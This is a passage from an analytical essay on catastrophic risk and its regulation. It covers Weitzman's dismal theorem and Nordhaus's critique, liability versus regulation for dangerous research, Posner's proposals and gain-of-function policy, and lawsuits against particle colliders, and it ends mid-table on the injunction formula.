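Sunstein ended the 2024 article by saying that no simple rule covers the hardest cases. He thought it reasonable to take strong protective measures when catastrophe is a genuine possibility, its probability is unknown, and waiting would be imprudent. He accepted that these measures might turn out to be excessive, but said they would at least help people sleep at night.

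That conclusion is surprising from Sunstein, who had argued that there are risks on every side because excessive precautions can also kill people. It is easiest to accept when the measures are cheap or the benefits they prevent are modest, as with a short delay to a collider. Sunstein also considered technologies, including artificial intelligence, that might bring either a catastrophe or a miracle. For those, his question about the worst case favours caution, while his question about what people would lose favours going ahead, and he did not claim to know how to weigh them.

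## When extreme outcomes dominate the sum: Weitzman's dismal theorem

Fat tails were one of the few cases in which Sunstein still allowed maximin. They are a problem even when analysts have probabilities, because an expected loss is a sum over every possible outcome, and that sum is finite only if the probabilities of the worst outcomes fall faster than the losses grow. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that for some catastrophes nobody can be sure this condition holds, a result he called the dismal theorem.

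In the following example, each disaster is ten times rarer than the one above it but twenty times as costly.

| Yearly chance | Loss | Expected loss | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $100 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | $2 trillion | $2 billion | $3 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $40 trillion | $4 billion | $7 billion |
| 1 in 100,000 | $800 trillion | $8 billion | $15 billion |
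| 1 in 1 million | $16 quadrillion | $16 billion | $31 billion |

Each row adds more than all the rows above it combined, so the total grows without limit as the list continues. If each disaster were only five times as costly as the one before, the total would never reach $2 billion.

An analyst who ignores outcomes rarer than 1 in 10,000 would report $7 billion. A simulation that draws 10,000 outcomes at random has a 1% chance of including the last row, which accounts for more than half of the total shown. Weitzman criticised simulations of climate policy for this reason, and wanted them to include outcomes in which people lose at least 99% of their consumption.

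### Why the harm grows so fast

Weitzman measured harm by its effect on welfare, using the power utility function:

U(C) = C^(1 − η) / (1 − η)

The value of one more dollar, or marginal utility, is C^(−η), where C is consumption as a fraction of today's and η is the same term as in the Ramsey equation. If η is 2, as in Weitzman's examples, a dollar is worth 100 times as much to people whose consumption has fallen to a tenth of today's level, and a million times as much if it has fallen to a thousandth. Marginal utility grows without limit as consumption approaches zero.

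The theorem concerns how much consumption people today should give up to guarantee their successors one more unit. Apart from discounting, this amount is the average of C^(−η) over all possible outcomes, where C is the successors' consumption relative to today's and η measures aversion to risk. A small chance that the successors will be destitute can therefore raise it greatly.

### Why limited data leave a fat tail

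If the logarithm of future consumption follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) and analysts know its spread, they will assign extreme outcomes a very low probability. But they have to estimate the spread from past data, which contain few or no extreme events.

Suppose that a result five units below the average would be a disaster. If the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 1, the chance of a result at least that bad is 1 in 3.5 million. If the standard deviation is 2, the chance is about 1 in 160. An analyst who is 99% sure that it is 1, and otherwise believes it is 2, should put the chance of disaster at about 1 in 16,000, more than 200 times the chance if it were certain to be 1. Ord and colleagues' formula for flawed safety arguments works the same way.

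With only two candidates for the spread, the tail would still become thin eventually. But Weitzman's analyst cannot rule out any value, however large, and averaging over all of them turns the normal distribution into a Student-t distribution. The two look much alike in the middle. Far out in the tail, if x is the fall in the logarithm of consumption and s is the standard deviation, the normal probability shrinks like e^(−x²/2s²). The Student-t probability shrinks only like 1/x^m, where m is larger when there are more data. Marginal utility grows like e^(ηx), so the products behave very differently:

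- Normal: e^(ηx − x²/2s²), which approaches zero because x² outgrows ηx.
- Student-t: e^(ηx) / x^m, which grows without limit because an exponential outgrows any fixed power.

The next table gives these products when η is 2 and s is 1, relative to their value when consumption does not fall. The Student-t distribution has ten degrees of freedom, which corresponds roughly to having eleven observations.

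| Consumption falls to | Marginal utility | Product, normal | Product, Student-t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 100 | 7.1 | 9.6 |
| 1/100 | 10,000 | 0.25 | 19 |
| 1/1,000 | 1 million | 0.00004 | 65 |
| 1/10,000 | 100 million | 0.00000000004 | 420 |

More data raise m and push the growth further out, but no finite amount of data prevents it. Discounting at 3% or 7% does not make an infinite sum finite either. Weitzman therefore thought the argument over discount rates in climate policy might matter less than the argument over the tail.

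### The value of civilisation as a cap

Weitzman did not conclude that people should give up everything they have. He set a floor, D, below which consumption cannot fall without killing people, and derived it from something like the value of a statistical life. Let λ be that value divided by consumption per person. When η is 2:

D = 1 / (1 + λ)

Studies of the value of individual lives suggest that λ is about 100, which puts the floor at about 1% of today's consumption. Weitzman thought that the value of civilisation, or of life on Earth, was presumably much higher. If λ is 1,000, the floor is about 0.1%, and the highest possible marginal utility rises from about 10,000 to about a million.

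The answer is now finite, but it depends heavily on λ, which nobody knows how to measure. If a catastrophe that would end civilisation has probability q, the share of consumption worth giving up to remove the danger is qλ / (1 + qλ). In Weitzman's example, q is 0.5% and λ is 1,000, so the share is 83%. It would be 33% if λ were 100 and 98% if λ were 10,000. This example has a single known probability and needs no fat tail, so it illustrates the cap rather than the theorem.

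The same is true of the dollar example. If no loss can exceed Posner's $600 trillion for human extinction, the endless list of disasters has an expected loss of $13.7 billion a year. If the limit is $24 quadrillion, which is Parson's lower figure without the hundredfold cut, the expected loss is $33.7 billion a year.

### How special the conditions are

The Yale economist William Nordhaus had built the best-known model of climate policy, which recommended modest cuts in emissions at first and deeper ones later. In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), he agreed that the choice of probability distribution matters but concluded that the theorem holds only under "limited" conditions. He objected to its treatment of near-zero consumption and to the shape of the tail it assumes.

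In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), Nordhaus imagined an asteroid that might destroy the Earth unless people paid $10 trillion to deflect it. Under the power utility function, they should pay even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10^1,000,000. Nordhaus argued that no society would do this, so marginal utility must have a limit. Weitzman had already accepted a limit. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), he replied that the difficulty remains, because the result still depends on how the analyst chose the very large number that replaces infinity.

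Nordhaus then asked how fat the tail is. Suppose that the chance of consumption falling below a fraction c of its former level is proportional to c^a. The average marginal utility is then finite only if η is less than a. From records of 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, Nordhaus estimated a at about 4.2 for falls in output of at least 15%, and at about 2.4 for falls of more than 70%. At Weitzman's η of 2 the sum is finite in both cases, but at an η of 3, which is within the range economists use, it is finite only in the first. (Nordhaus set the threshold for η at a + 1, which makes his case look safer than it is.)

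These records are useful evidence about wars and depressions, but less useful about a global catastrophe. A ruined country can trade with others and receive aid, and no country in the data lost everything. Weitzman also applied the Student-t distribution to the logarithm of consumption, which gives a fatter tail than Nordhaus tested. With that tail, the average is infinite for any positive η.

Nordhaus also used 400,000 years of Antarctic ice records to calculate a physical limit on warming of about 12°C for a doubling of the carbon dioxide in the air. A firm limit would make the tail of the probability distribution for warming thin, but Weitzman had pointed out that the harm from 12°C of warming would itself be extremely uncertain.

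### When a thin tail justifies as much action

Fat-tailed and thin-tailed distributions can give similar probabilities for moderate outcomes but very different ones for extreme outcomes. Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, fitted one of each to the same estimates, so that under both, a doubling of carbon dioxide had a 50% chance of causing at least 3°C of warming and a 15% chance of causing at least 4.5°C. The chance of at least 10°C was 1.4% with the fat tail and less than 1 in a million with the thin one.

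Weitzman conceded that even this difference matters little unless extreme warming is extremely harmful. In the version of Nordhaus's model that he examined, 10°C of warming reduces output by only 19%, so after two centuries of 2% annual growth, people would be 44 times as rich as today instead of 55 times. Nordhaus had not designed the damage formula for such high temperatures, and Weitzman found its results at those temperatures unconvincing.

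Robert Pindyck took this further. Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, assumed far greater harm, with T degrees of warming reducing consumption to 1/(1 + T) of its normal level. He compared a thin-tailed exponential distribution with a fat-tailed Pareto distribution, each with about a 10% chance of at least 4.5°C by the end of the century. He then supposed that marginal utility stops rising at some temperature. His formulas give these averages when η is 2:

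| Marginal utility stops rising at | Average, thin tail | Average, fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 5°C | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 10°C | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 15°C | 13.0 | 17.0 |
| Never | 13.0 | Infinite |

When marginal utility stops rising at 5°C, the thin-tailed distribution justifies more spending on prevention than the fat-tailed one. It gives a 22% chance of at least 3°C, compared with 16%, and moderately bad outcomes count for more once the weight on extreme ones is capped. Pindyck concluded that economists had paid too much attention to whether the tail is fat. Whether it is fat or thin, a serious danger can justify expensive precautions if its probability is high enough and the precautions work.

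Under his argument, a fat tail does not automatically justify extreme spending. But the tail still matters, as the row for 15°C shows, and the argument gives no way to choose the temperature at which marginal utility stops rising. That choice raises the same problem as Weitzman's λ.

### Every conceivable disaster

If the theorem applies to climate change, it might also apply to anything that could conceivably end civilisation. Nordhaus wrote that people who accepted it would probably "dissolve in a sea of anxiety". Weitzman called this "rhetorical excess" and replied that only about half a dozen other dangers were serious candidates. He added that each might deserve its own rough estimate, but that their existence was no reason to ignore climate change.

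Weitzman thought climate change more worrying than the other potential catastrophes because people know less about its limits. Natural selection has tested countless combinations of genes, so genetically modified crops are unlikely to overrun wild plants. Astronomers know roughly how often large asteroids arrive. But over the previous 800,000 years, carbon dioxide had stayed below 300 parts per million and had never risen by 25 parts per million within a thousand years. By 2009 it was 385 parts per million, and the latest rise of 25 parts per million had taken only ten years.

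Weitzman guessed that there was a 5% chance of more than 10°C of warming in about two centuries, and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. The second figure is about 5,000 times the chance of a once-in-100-million-years asteroid impact over the same period. He started from 22 studies of warming and added the carbon that thawing soils might release. The eventual warming from doubled carbon dioxide is roughly 1.2°C divided by (1 − g), where g measures how strongly warming reinforces itself. Adding 0.067 to g for the released carbon raises a central estimate of 3°C to only 3.6°C, but raises 7°C to 11.5°C and 10°C to 22.6°C.

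Weitzman called the resulting odds "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates". Nordhaus objected that Weitzman had averaged the studies' upper limits instead of combining their evidence, which would normally narrow the range. Weitzman answered that the studies used different models, so they were not repeated measurements of one thing. This is a reasonable argument for a wide range, but it doesn't support any particular odds.

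His comparison also covered only crops and asteroids, the easier cases because people have a good deal of experience with them. He listed strangelets and nanotechnology too, but did not explain why they should worry people less than the climate, even though there is even less past data on them.

The objection is harder to answer when regulation might itself cause a disaster. Weitzman asked how to compare the climate's fat tail with those of nuclear power and geoengineering (deliberate cooling of the planet), and admitted he did not know. If acting and not acting both have an infinite expected loss, the difference between them is undefined. Capping the losses makes the comparison possible. For example, if a policy lowers one chance of ending civilisation from 3 in a million to 1 in a million but creates a new chance of 2 in a million, it gains nothing, whatever finite value is placed on civilisation.

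Weitzman also argued that someone who finds a fat-tailed and a thin-tailed model equally credible should lean towards the fat-tailed one, just as a homeowner who gets conflicting advice about fire insurance has good reason to buy it. This is sensible when the precaution is as safe as insurance, but if some model predicts that the precaution could itself cause a catastrophe, the same reasoning supports not taking it.

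### What later work settled

Later critics mostly accepted Weitzman's derivation and disputed when it applies. Economists worked out which utility functions keep expected welfare finite even with fat tails. In a statistical test of three widely used climate models, two did not have tails fat enough for the theorem to apply. The third did at low discount rates under most estimation methods.

An infinite value for the first guaranteed unit of consumption also does not mean that people should give up everything to provide more. Suppose they could store 1% of today's consumption in a way that would survive any disaster. Their successors could then never have less than that, and with η at 2 the next unit would be worth at most 10,000 times its value today. The example has limits, since climate policy offers no such guarantee and stored goods would be useless after extinction.

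Whether people can learn in time remains open. Gerard Roe and Yoram Bauman, in a paper on climate change and fat tails, emphasised that the ocean warms very slowly, so the highest temperatures would take a long time to arrive. The delay gives people more time to change course and reduces the discounted loss. Weitzman doubted the delay would be long enough, because about 35% of any carbon dioxide added to the air is still there after a century and about 20% after a thousand years.

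Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, found no universal rule for when to rely on cost-benefit analysis, but a regulator can still test individual cases. In Nordhaus's example, a building code that ignores earthquakes with less than a 1% chance each year keeps houses 100 metres from a fault. The regulator repeats the calculation with cut-offs of 0.1%, 0.01% and so on. If the distance soon stops changing, rarer earthquakes do not affect the decision. If it keeps growing, from 200 metres to 400 and then 1,000, the required distance depends on the cut-off the regulator chooses.

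A regulator can vary the cap on losses in the same way. If the preferred policy stays the same across all the values tried, uncertainty about the tail is no reason to delay it. If the policy changes, officials should publish the assumption that changed it, because readers could not see it from a single figure.

Neither test measures what a precaution would achieve, and the theorem does not model policies. Nordhaus agreed with Parson that a danger nobody can reduce should not affect spending, however much it adds to the expected loss. Weitzman likewise asked how much of the tail a policy would remove and at what cost. He wanted more research on extreme outcomes and on geoengineering as an emergency measure, although he warned that geoengineering had "its own fat-tailed problems".

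## Deciding who may restrict basic research

A regulator who has finished the calculations still needs the authority to act on them. Most dangerous activities require no prior permission, but courts make people pay for harm they carelessly cause. Economists like this arrangement because people who expect to pay for accidents have a reason to prevent them. Because it works badly for experiments that might cause a catastrophe, there is an economic case for deciding in advance who may stop them.

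### Liability and regulation

The economist Steven Shavell compared the two approaches in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He thought the choice between them depended on four things:

1. Who knows more about the danger. If the injurer does, liability has the advantage, because it leaves the choice of precautions to him.
2. Whether the injurer could pay for all the harm. If not, the threat of a lawsuit is too weak.
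3. Whether he might escape a lawsuit altogether, for example because nobody can trace the harm to him.
4. What each system costs to run. Courts have work to do only after an accident, while regulators must supervise everyone.

Extinction would leave no plaintiff, defendant or court, but liability also fails to deter much smaller catastrophes, because a laboratory can lose only what it owns. Suppose a virus laboratory has assets of $1 billion and a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of starting an epidemic that does $1 trillion of damage. Society's expected loss is $100 million a year, but the laboratory's is only $100,000. A safety system that costs $1 million a year and halves the danger would reduce society's expected loss by $50 million a year but the laboratory's by only $50,000, so a laboratory that considers only its own finances will not buy it.

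Under compulsory insurance, careless laboratories would pay higher premiums, but premiums for very unlikely disasters could far exceed the expected loss. According to the chapter on insurance in the volume by Bostrom and Cirkovic, underwriters have a rule of thumb that cover should never cost less than 1% of the sum insured, however remote the danger. At that price, $1 trillion of cover would cost $10 billion a year, 100 times the expected loss, assuming any insurer could pay such a claim.

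Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2012), in *Addressing Catastrophic Risks*, proposed matching the remedy to the kind of catastrophe, which they classified by how many people cause it and whether those people also suffer from it. Climate change is a "commons catastrophe", because most of humanity contributes to it and is exposed to it. The Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010 was an "external catastrophe", because one company was in charge and other people bore much of the loss. For such cases they wanted stronger liability, which would shift much of the responsibility for safety from regulators to the companies that create the danger.

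A collider accident would also be an external catastrophe with very few causes, but liability would not be a suitable remedy. It could work for BP because the company survived and was rich enough to pay enormous damages. Viscusi and Zeckhauser noted that no sum can compensate a person for being killed, so the law should concentrate on preventing deaths. Private bargaining cannot replace liability either, because a laboratory could not negotiate with everyone on Earth. That leaves regulation, which is weakest on Shavell's first point because the people who best understand an unprecedented experiment are usually the ones who want to run it.

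### Scientists as judges of their own experiments

Posner wrote in *How to reduce the catastrophic risks* that protective measures "cannot be left to scientists". His main evidence was the safety review at Brookhaven, where the laboratory had chosen the assessors. Stone reports that Posner thought all four assessors had a stake in the success of the collider, RHIC, because it could bring them prestige, better positions and personal satisfaction. They dismissed the possibility of a disaster but hoped that RHIC would produce a strangelet, which would have been a great discovery.

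This argument is about incentives. Hemel noted in *The End of the World As We Know It?* that Posner did not accuse the researchers of bad motives. The physicists would die along with everyone else, but their own risk gives them little reason for caution. At Posner's guess of a 1 in 10 million chance of disaster each year, someone who values his life at $7 million should pay only 70 cents a year to avoid the risk to himself. A successful experiment may be worth far more than that to his career. By Posner's figures, the expected loss to everyone was $60 million a year.

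It is difficult to find anyone else who can do the job. *Uncertain Risks* (2022) points out that uncertainty is unavoidable in experimental research, because its purpose is to go beyond what people already know. An outsider cannot look up the failure rate of a new kind of collision. But Kent's work on the strangelet limits shows that a competent physicist from outside the laboratory can find mistakes that insiders missed and persuade them to withdraw claims. The great weakness of his criticism as a safeguard was that nobody had to wait for it before going ahead.

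Whoever commissions a risk review also chooses the question it answers. Johnson warned that scientists can shield an experiment from challenge by how they frame its risks. Brookhaven's committee considered whether a disaster was physically plausible, but did not have to decide whether the knowledge was worth the remaining risk.

### Posner's proposals

Posner proposed several new institutions, which Stone stresses were meant for discussion more than for immediate action. They would have had very different powers.

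The mildest proposal was a centre to assess catastrophic risks and plan responses to them. McCluskey thought it came closest to correcting the bad incentives behind the neglect of these dangers, because it would presumably have to convince people of the risks to justify its existence. That could also tempt it to exaggerate them. Exaggeration would do less harm here than in most places, because laboratories have the opposite bias, and officials who heard from both would be better informed than those who heard only from the laboratory. But the centre should not also make the final decision.

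*Catastrophic Risk Review* (2022) later made a similar proposal. It offers draft language for a presidential order under which the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which Sunstein once ran, would convene a working group to assess catastrophic risks across the government. The draft names pandemics, asteroids, weapons of mass destruction, AI and bioengineering. Using an existing office avoids creating an agency whose budget depends on fear. But that office reviews regulations, so a dangerous experiment that no regulation covers could still go unreviewed.

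Posner also wanted a federal body to examine dangerous research projects. According to the reviewer in Mises Daily, it would carry out a cost-benefit analysis of each one. The body's influence would depend on when officials received its analyses and whether they had to follow them. Posner hoped that neutral experts would report on the RHIC upgrade before the government decided whether to fund it.

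Funders have strong influence over collider research. In his chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic, Posner doubted that taxpayers should support research whose main purpose is to satisfy scientific curiosity, and suggested that the universities employing the physicists could pay for it. If there was no good general case for the subsidy, he thought, even a slight risk of global catastrophe became a compelling reason to end it. He could therefore argue against publicly funding the experiment without showing that it should be illegal.

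The Mises Daily reviewer, a libertarian, objected that the state had created the danger Posner wanted another part of the state to assess, since RHIC belongs to the Department of Energy and no private investor had much reason to build such a machine. The reviewer would have ended the funding. Posner answered that privatisation was "politically unrealistic", which is a reason to expect failure but hardly an objection to trying. By 2008 their positions on the subsidy were closer than the review suggests.

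The same reviewer argued that governments are the greatest danger of all, having killed at least 170 million of their own people in the twentieth century. This is a serious objection to Posner's proposals for surveillance and harsher policing, but a weak one to a body that could only advise against funding a collider, since a dictator could do little harm with that power. The reviewer also concluded that the law should probably forbid a billionaire from building a private collider with even a 1 in 100 billion chance of destroying the Earth, because the harm would reach people who had not consented. Although the reviewer strongly opposed regulation, this prohibition is far stricter than Posner's calculations would justify.

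Posner's science court would have had more formal power, since it would decide lawsuits. Its judges would be volunteers with training in a physical science. Stone describes a hearing without a jury or the usual questioning of witnesses, in which the judge would discuss the evidence at a round table with scientists chosen by some neutral procedure. Posner disliked the existing system, in which lawyers coach their experts to support their side. He also wanted law students to show competence in a natural science, although he had earlier proposed shortening law school to two years.

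Fischhoff wrote in Issues in Science and Technology that a cynic would expect scientists to favour "courts" in which they settle their own disputes by the methods they know best. McCluskey pointed to a precedent, the specialised court that already hears patent appeals in the United States. He cited a book by Adam Jaffe and Josh Lerner as strong evidence that sending appeals there had led special interests to dominate the patent system. Posner conceded that there was no convincing evidence that this court did better than ordinary ones, and McCluskey found him ambivalent about the idea of specialised courts.

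The criticism is persuasive for a dispute like the one over the collider. A round table of particle physicists would understand the evidence better than a jury, but most of them would belong to the profession whose work was in dispute. Choosing scientists from neighbouring fields would reduce the problem but also sacrifice some expertise. McCluskey preferred to keep the existing courts and have them weigh published papers by their citation counts and the standing of the journal. That would not have helped Kent, one critic facing two well-known groups.

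One of Posner's two international proposals was an environmental agency under the United Nations, which would have set limits on pollution, not on research. Stone doubted that it could do anything, since nobody would enforce its orders against the United States. He had more hope for California, whose car market was so large that its emission standards might change vehicles everywhere. Posner argued similarly in his 2008 chapter that if North America, Europe and Japan taxed emissions heavily, carmakers would develop cleaner engines even if China did nothing. That reasoning weakens the case for a world agency, because a few large markets could achieve most of the reduction in emissions without one.

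The other international body, an agency against biological weapons, would set and verify security standards for laboratories, keep dangerous people away from lethal germs and the training to use them, and regulate the publication of research. Posner thought it had to be international because a country that restricts its own scientists loses their work while scientists elsewhere carry on. McCluskey objected that a single central government has all the faults of a monopoly, whereas people can choose among many small ones. Competition between governments is usually good for that reason, but it is harmful when research is dangerous, because a project can move to whichever country has the laxest rules, and an epidemic that starts there can spread everywhere.

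Posner applied the same reasoning to foreign students. WBUR's *Preparing for Catastrophe* (2005), a summary of a radio interview, described him as open to restricting what they could study. He was more cautious in his book. Stone reports that Posner opposed a complete ban because students would study in other countries instead, and the ban would hurt American universities and foreign relations. He thought the existing limits on access to the most lethal germs and toxins were enough.

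### Freedom of inquiry

Reviewing projects one at a time assumes that officials can weigh each project's value against its danger. Parson doubted that they could do this for colliders, and described how people disagree when the research itself is the hazard. Some regard the pursuit of fundamental knowledge as one of humanity's noblest aims. Others would see a decision to stop as a sign of maturity that leaves more effort for justice, beauty and spiritual life, and still others would see it as a return to superstition. They cannot each act on their own view, because a single collider exposes everyone to the same risk. Parson also pointed out that American and European governments had chosen to build colliders.

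Parson wrote that many scientists too quickly assume a free society must leave them alone, apart from restraints they adopt themselves, such as the guidelines on recombinant DNA that biologists drew up at Asilomar, California, in 1975. He thought this claim was self-interested and might well be false. But he complained that Posner discussed only the scientists' failings. He argued that advocates of security had not shown that they could be trusted with people's liberties either, and that the public could not check their decisions because some of the evidence about weapons would have to stay secret. He knew of no obvious way to design a process that was both secret and trusted.

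Posner replied to civil libertarians that a successful attack would reduce their freedom more than the precautions they opposed. In his example, the American Civil Liberties Union had objected before 2001 to screening passengers who had visited countries that sponsored terrorism. He thought such screening might conceivably have prevented the attacks of 11 September and the restrictions that followed. The argument is reasonable for a measure that probably works, but it can justify almost any measure if nobody has to show that it would work.

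Economics can still narrow the dispute. Even someone who values knowledge for its own sake may want to know whether an experiment could wait five years for a better safety argument, or whether a safer experiment would answer the same question. These are ordinary economic questions, and many supporters of research who would never accept a ban would accept a delay.

### A test: making pathogens more dangerous

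Governments have more practice deciding who may restrict research in biology than in physics. Stone recounts an example that alarmed Posner. Australian scientists trying to make a contraceptive vaccine for mice accidentally produced a lethal virus, and a team at St. Louis University later made a deadlier one. Both teams published, and Posner thought the first paper gave terrorists a blueprint.

A larger dispute began in 2011 over research on H5N1 bird flu, which had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it but rarely passed from person to person. Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, both with American government funding, had made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research. Supporters said the work would show which mutations to watch for in nature. That December, the National Science Advisory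 Board for Biosecurity, which advises the American government, recommended that the two teams leave the details out of their papers.

Flu researchers then agreed to a voluntary 60-day pause, which lasted about a year. In March 2012 the board reversed itself after seeing revised papers and new information, including Fouchier's clarification that the ferrets infected through the air had not died. It supported Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6, and both appeared in full. Posner had wanted limits on such "recipes", but the case shows that limits imposed at publication come late. By the time the board saw the manuscripts, the viruses existed and other scientists had heard about the results.

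The government therefore moved its controls to an earlier stage. In October 2014, after anthrax accidents at one federal laboratory and the discovery of forgotten smallpox vials at another, it stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It also paid a consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific, for an approximately 1,000-page study of the risks and benefits. Posner had wanted a very similar process for the RHIC upgrade, with a pause, an outside analysis, and then a decision about funding.

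The analysis did not produce agreement. The epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby had estimated in 2014 that each year of such work in one high-security laboratory carried a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic. Fouchier replied that, with his own laboratory's precautions, this would happen less than once in 33 billion years. The estimates differ by a factor of more than 3 million, although biologists, unlike collider physicists, have records of laboratory infections. Gryphon mostly compared altered viruses with natural ones. That comparison shows which experiments add most to the danger, but not whether the total is acceptable.

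Funding resumed in December 2017 under a new procedure. The National Institutes of Health, which pays for most of this research, would refer the most worrying proposals to a committee in its parent department, which would weigh risks and benefits before any money was awarded. By 2021 the committee had reviewed only three projects. Critics objected that the agency that wanted the research done decided which proposals the reviewers saw, and that the public did not know who the reviewers were. This supports Posner's warning about interested judges, and suggests that the most important judgement may be whether to refer a project at all. It is also a concrete example of the secrecy that worried Parson.

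The COVID-19 pandemic made the debate far more bitter. American money had supported research on bat coronaviruses at a laboratory in Wuhan, the city where the disease first appeared, and investigators still disagree about whether the virus came from an animal or a laboratory. If even a pandemic that killed millions cannot be traced to its source, Shavell's third condition strongly favours regulation, because a careless laboratory would have little reason to fear a lawsuit.

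In May 2024 the White House published a broader policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before that date, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which called for a replacement within 120 days. The order ended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" (work that makes a germ more harmful or more contagious) in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight, and paused that funding elsewhere until the new policy was ready. Violators could lose federal grants for up to five years. The National Institutes of Health suspended dozens of projects that summer, including some on tuberculosis that researchers said posed no pandemic danger. The White House missed its September deadline.

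Posner's belief that national controls would achieve little seems only partly right. American funding rules applied to Fouchier's work in Rotterdam because he depended on American grants. But they did not apply to Hualan Chen's group in Harbin, which in 2013 reported making 127 hybrids of H5N1 and a human flu virus, some of which spread through the air between guinea pigs. The rules also do not bind a company that pays for its own experiments. The 2025 order asked for a strategy to cover such work, including new legislation if necessary.

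Two of his other predictions have held up better. In a talk that Reason reported in 2005, he said that confining smallpox to two laboratories would not help for long, because biologists would soon be able to build the virus from purchased chemicals. By 2017 a Canadian team had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA ordered by mail. He warned in his 2008 chapter that every new laboratory working on defences adds people who could mount an attack. That year the FBI concluded that an Army biodefence scientist had sent the anthrax letters of 2001, although a National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the genetic evidence alone could not prove it.

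## Asking a court to stop an experiment

A citizen who thinks a laboratory and its funders have misjudged a danger can ask a court to stop the experiment. Walter Wagner of Hawaii tried this with both colliders. His 1999 letter to *Scientific American* set off the scare over RHIC, and he then sued to stop that collider from running. The courts dismissed his suits, and the collider went ahead.

In March 2008 Wagner and Luis Sancho, a Spanish citizen living in Hawaii, sued over the LHC without a lawyer. They alleged that it might create a strangelet, a black hole or a magnetic monopole, a hypothetical particle that has only one magnetic pole and might break up ordinary atoms. Because CERN had built the machine in Europe, they needed an American law that could apply to it. They sued under the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to publish an environmental impact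 statement before any "major Federal action" that would significantly affect the environment.

In September 2008, Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al*. The United States had paid $531 million towards the LHC, about 9% of an estimated construction cost of $5.84 billion, and earlier courts had found 10% too little to make a project federal. The United States also had no vote on CERN's council and no say in running the machine. Gillmor therefore found no major federal action, and without one she had no jurisdiction. The plaintiffs had also invoked the European version of the precautionary principle, but no treaty or statute had made it American law. Gillmor accepted that scientists disagreed about the collider and that the debate concerned "more than just the physicists", but she thought it was a matter for politics.

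In August 2010 a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, upheld the dismissal for a different reason. It held in *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010) that Wagner lacked standing, the right to bring the case. A plaintiff must show a credible threat of injury, a defendant who caused it, and a remedy that the court can order. Wagner's fear was speculative, and CERN, not the American agencies, ran the collider. He had never properly served CERN with the lawsuit, so no order could bind it.

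According to Tan's law-review blog post, the government had also argued that the injury was not personal to Sancho because the accident would have to destroy the whole world to affect him. That argument is weak, because a person's own death is a personal injury no matter how many others die. The objection that the fear was speculative is stronger, though courts have let people sue over small risks. In 2006 another appeals court allowed an environmental group's suit over a fumigant that gave each person about a 1 in 200,000 chance of skin cancer, because two to four of the group's half a million members would probably fall ill. A collider plaintiff cannot make that argument, because the 120 deaths that Kent calculated for RHIC are only an average, and almost certainly nobody would die.

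### The European cases

A Swiss court dismissed another suit because a treaty protects CERN from legal action in Switzerland. The European Court of Human Rights received a request for emergency measures and refused it in a short email that gave no reasons.

In Germany, a woman asked the courts to make the government use its membership of CERN to prevent the LHC from running at full power. Administrative courts in North Rhine-Westphalia turned her down in 2008, and the Constitutional Court then found her complaint inadmissible because she had not substantiated it (BVerfG 2010). According to the judgment as quoted in *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010), she could not explain coherently how the disaster would happen, and the overwhelming scientific opinion was that the experiments posed no danger. The court added that she had to show some conceivable link between the experiments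 and the disaster, even when the harm she alleged was the destruction of the Earth. This rule is sensible because otherwise a claimant could make up for missing evidence by alleging a bigger catastrophe.

A later ruling in North Rhine-Westphalia came closest to weighing the risk itself. Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says* quotes the state's justice ministry as calling a hazard "impossible" in view of CERN's safety reports of 2003 and 2008. That finding relies on reports commissioned by CERN, whose machine was in dispute. None of these courts based its ruling on whether the research was worth the risk.

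Judges can deal with such questions when they have jurisdiction. In 1997 a federal court in Hawaii refused to stop the launch of the Cassini space probe, which carried 32.8 kilograms of plutonium. Johnson notes that the court used estimates of an accident's costs and probabilities. Cassini was a NASA mission, so nobody could argue that the federal government was only an observer.

### The formula for a preliminary injunction

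Johnson thought a better-planned suit could have brought CERN under a court's jurisdiction. In *The Black Hole Case* he suggested suing in Illinois, where Fermilab, a federal physics laboratory, was due to process about an eighth of the LHC's data. CERN's treaty immunity did not extend to the United States, and an organization that does business in a state can normally be sued there.

Because a full trial might take years, the plaintiffs would first ask for a preliminary injunction, an order that halts an activity until the trial is over. Courts word the test differently but generally ask how likely the plaintiff is to win and how much a wrong ruling on the injunction would harm each side. Many courts used a sliding scale, under which a plaintiff who would suffer far more than the defendant needed only to raise "serious questions".

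Posner turned this test into a formula in *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986), a dispute between a large distributor of medical supplies and a small maker of surgical staplers. The judge should grant the injunction if:

P × (harm to the plaintiff if refused) > (1 − P) × (harm to the defendant if granted)

P is the chance that the plaintiff will win at trial. The left side is the expected cost of wrongly refusing the injunction, and the right side is the expected cost of wrongly granting it. Suppose a distributor has a 60% chance of winning and would lose $2 million without an injunction, while the manufacturer would lose $2.5 million with one. The left side is $1.2 million and the right side is $1 million, so the judge should grant the injunction. Posner described the formula as a procedural counterpart to the Hand formula.

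Suppose pausing a collider would cost $1 billion. The formula then gives the lowest chance of winning that would entitle the plaintiff to an injunction.

| Harm if the judge refuses | Chance of winning that the plaintiff needs |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | More than 1 in 2 |
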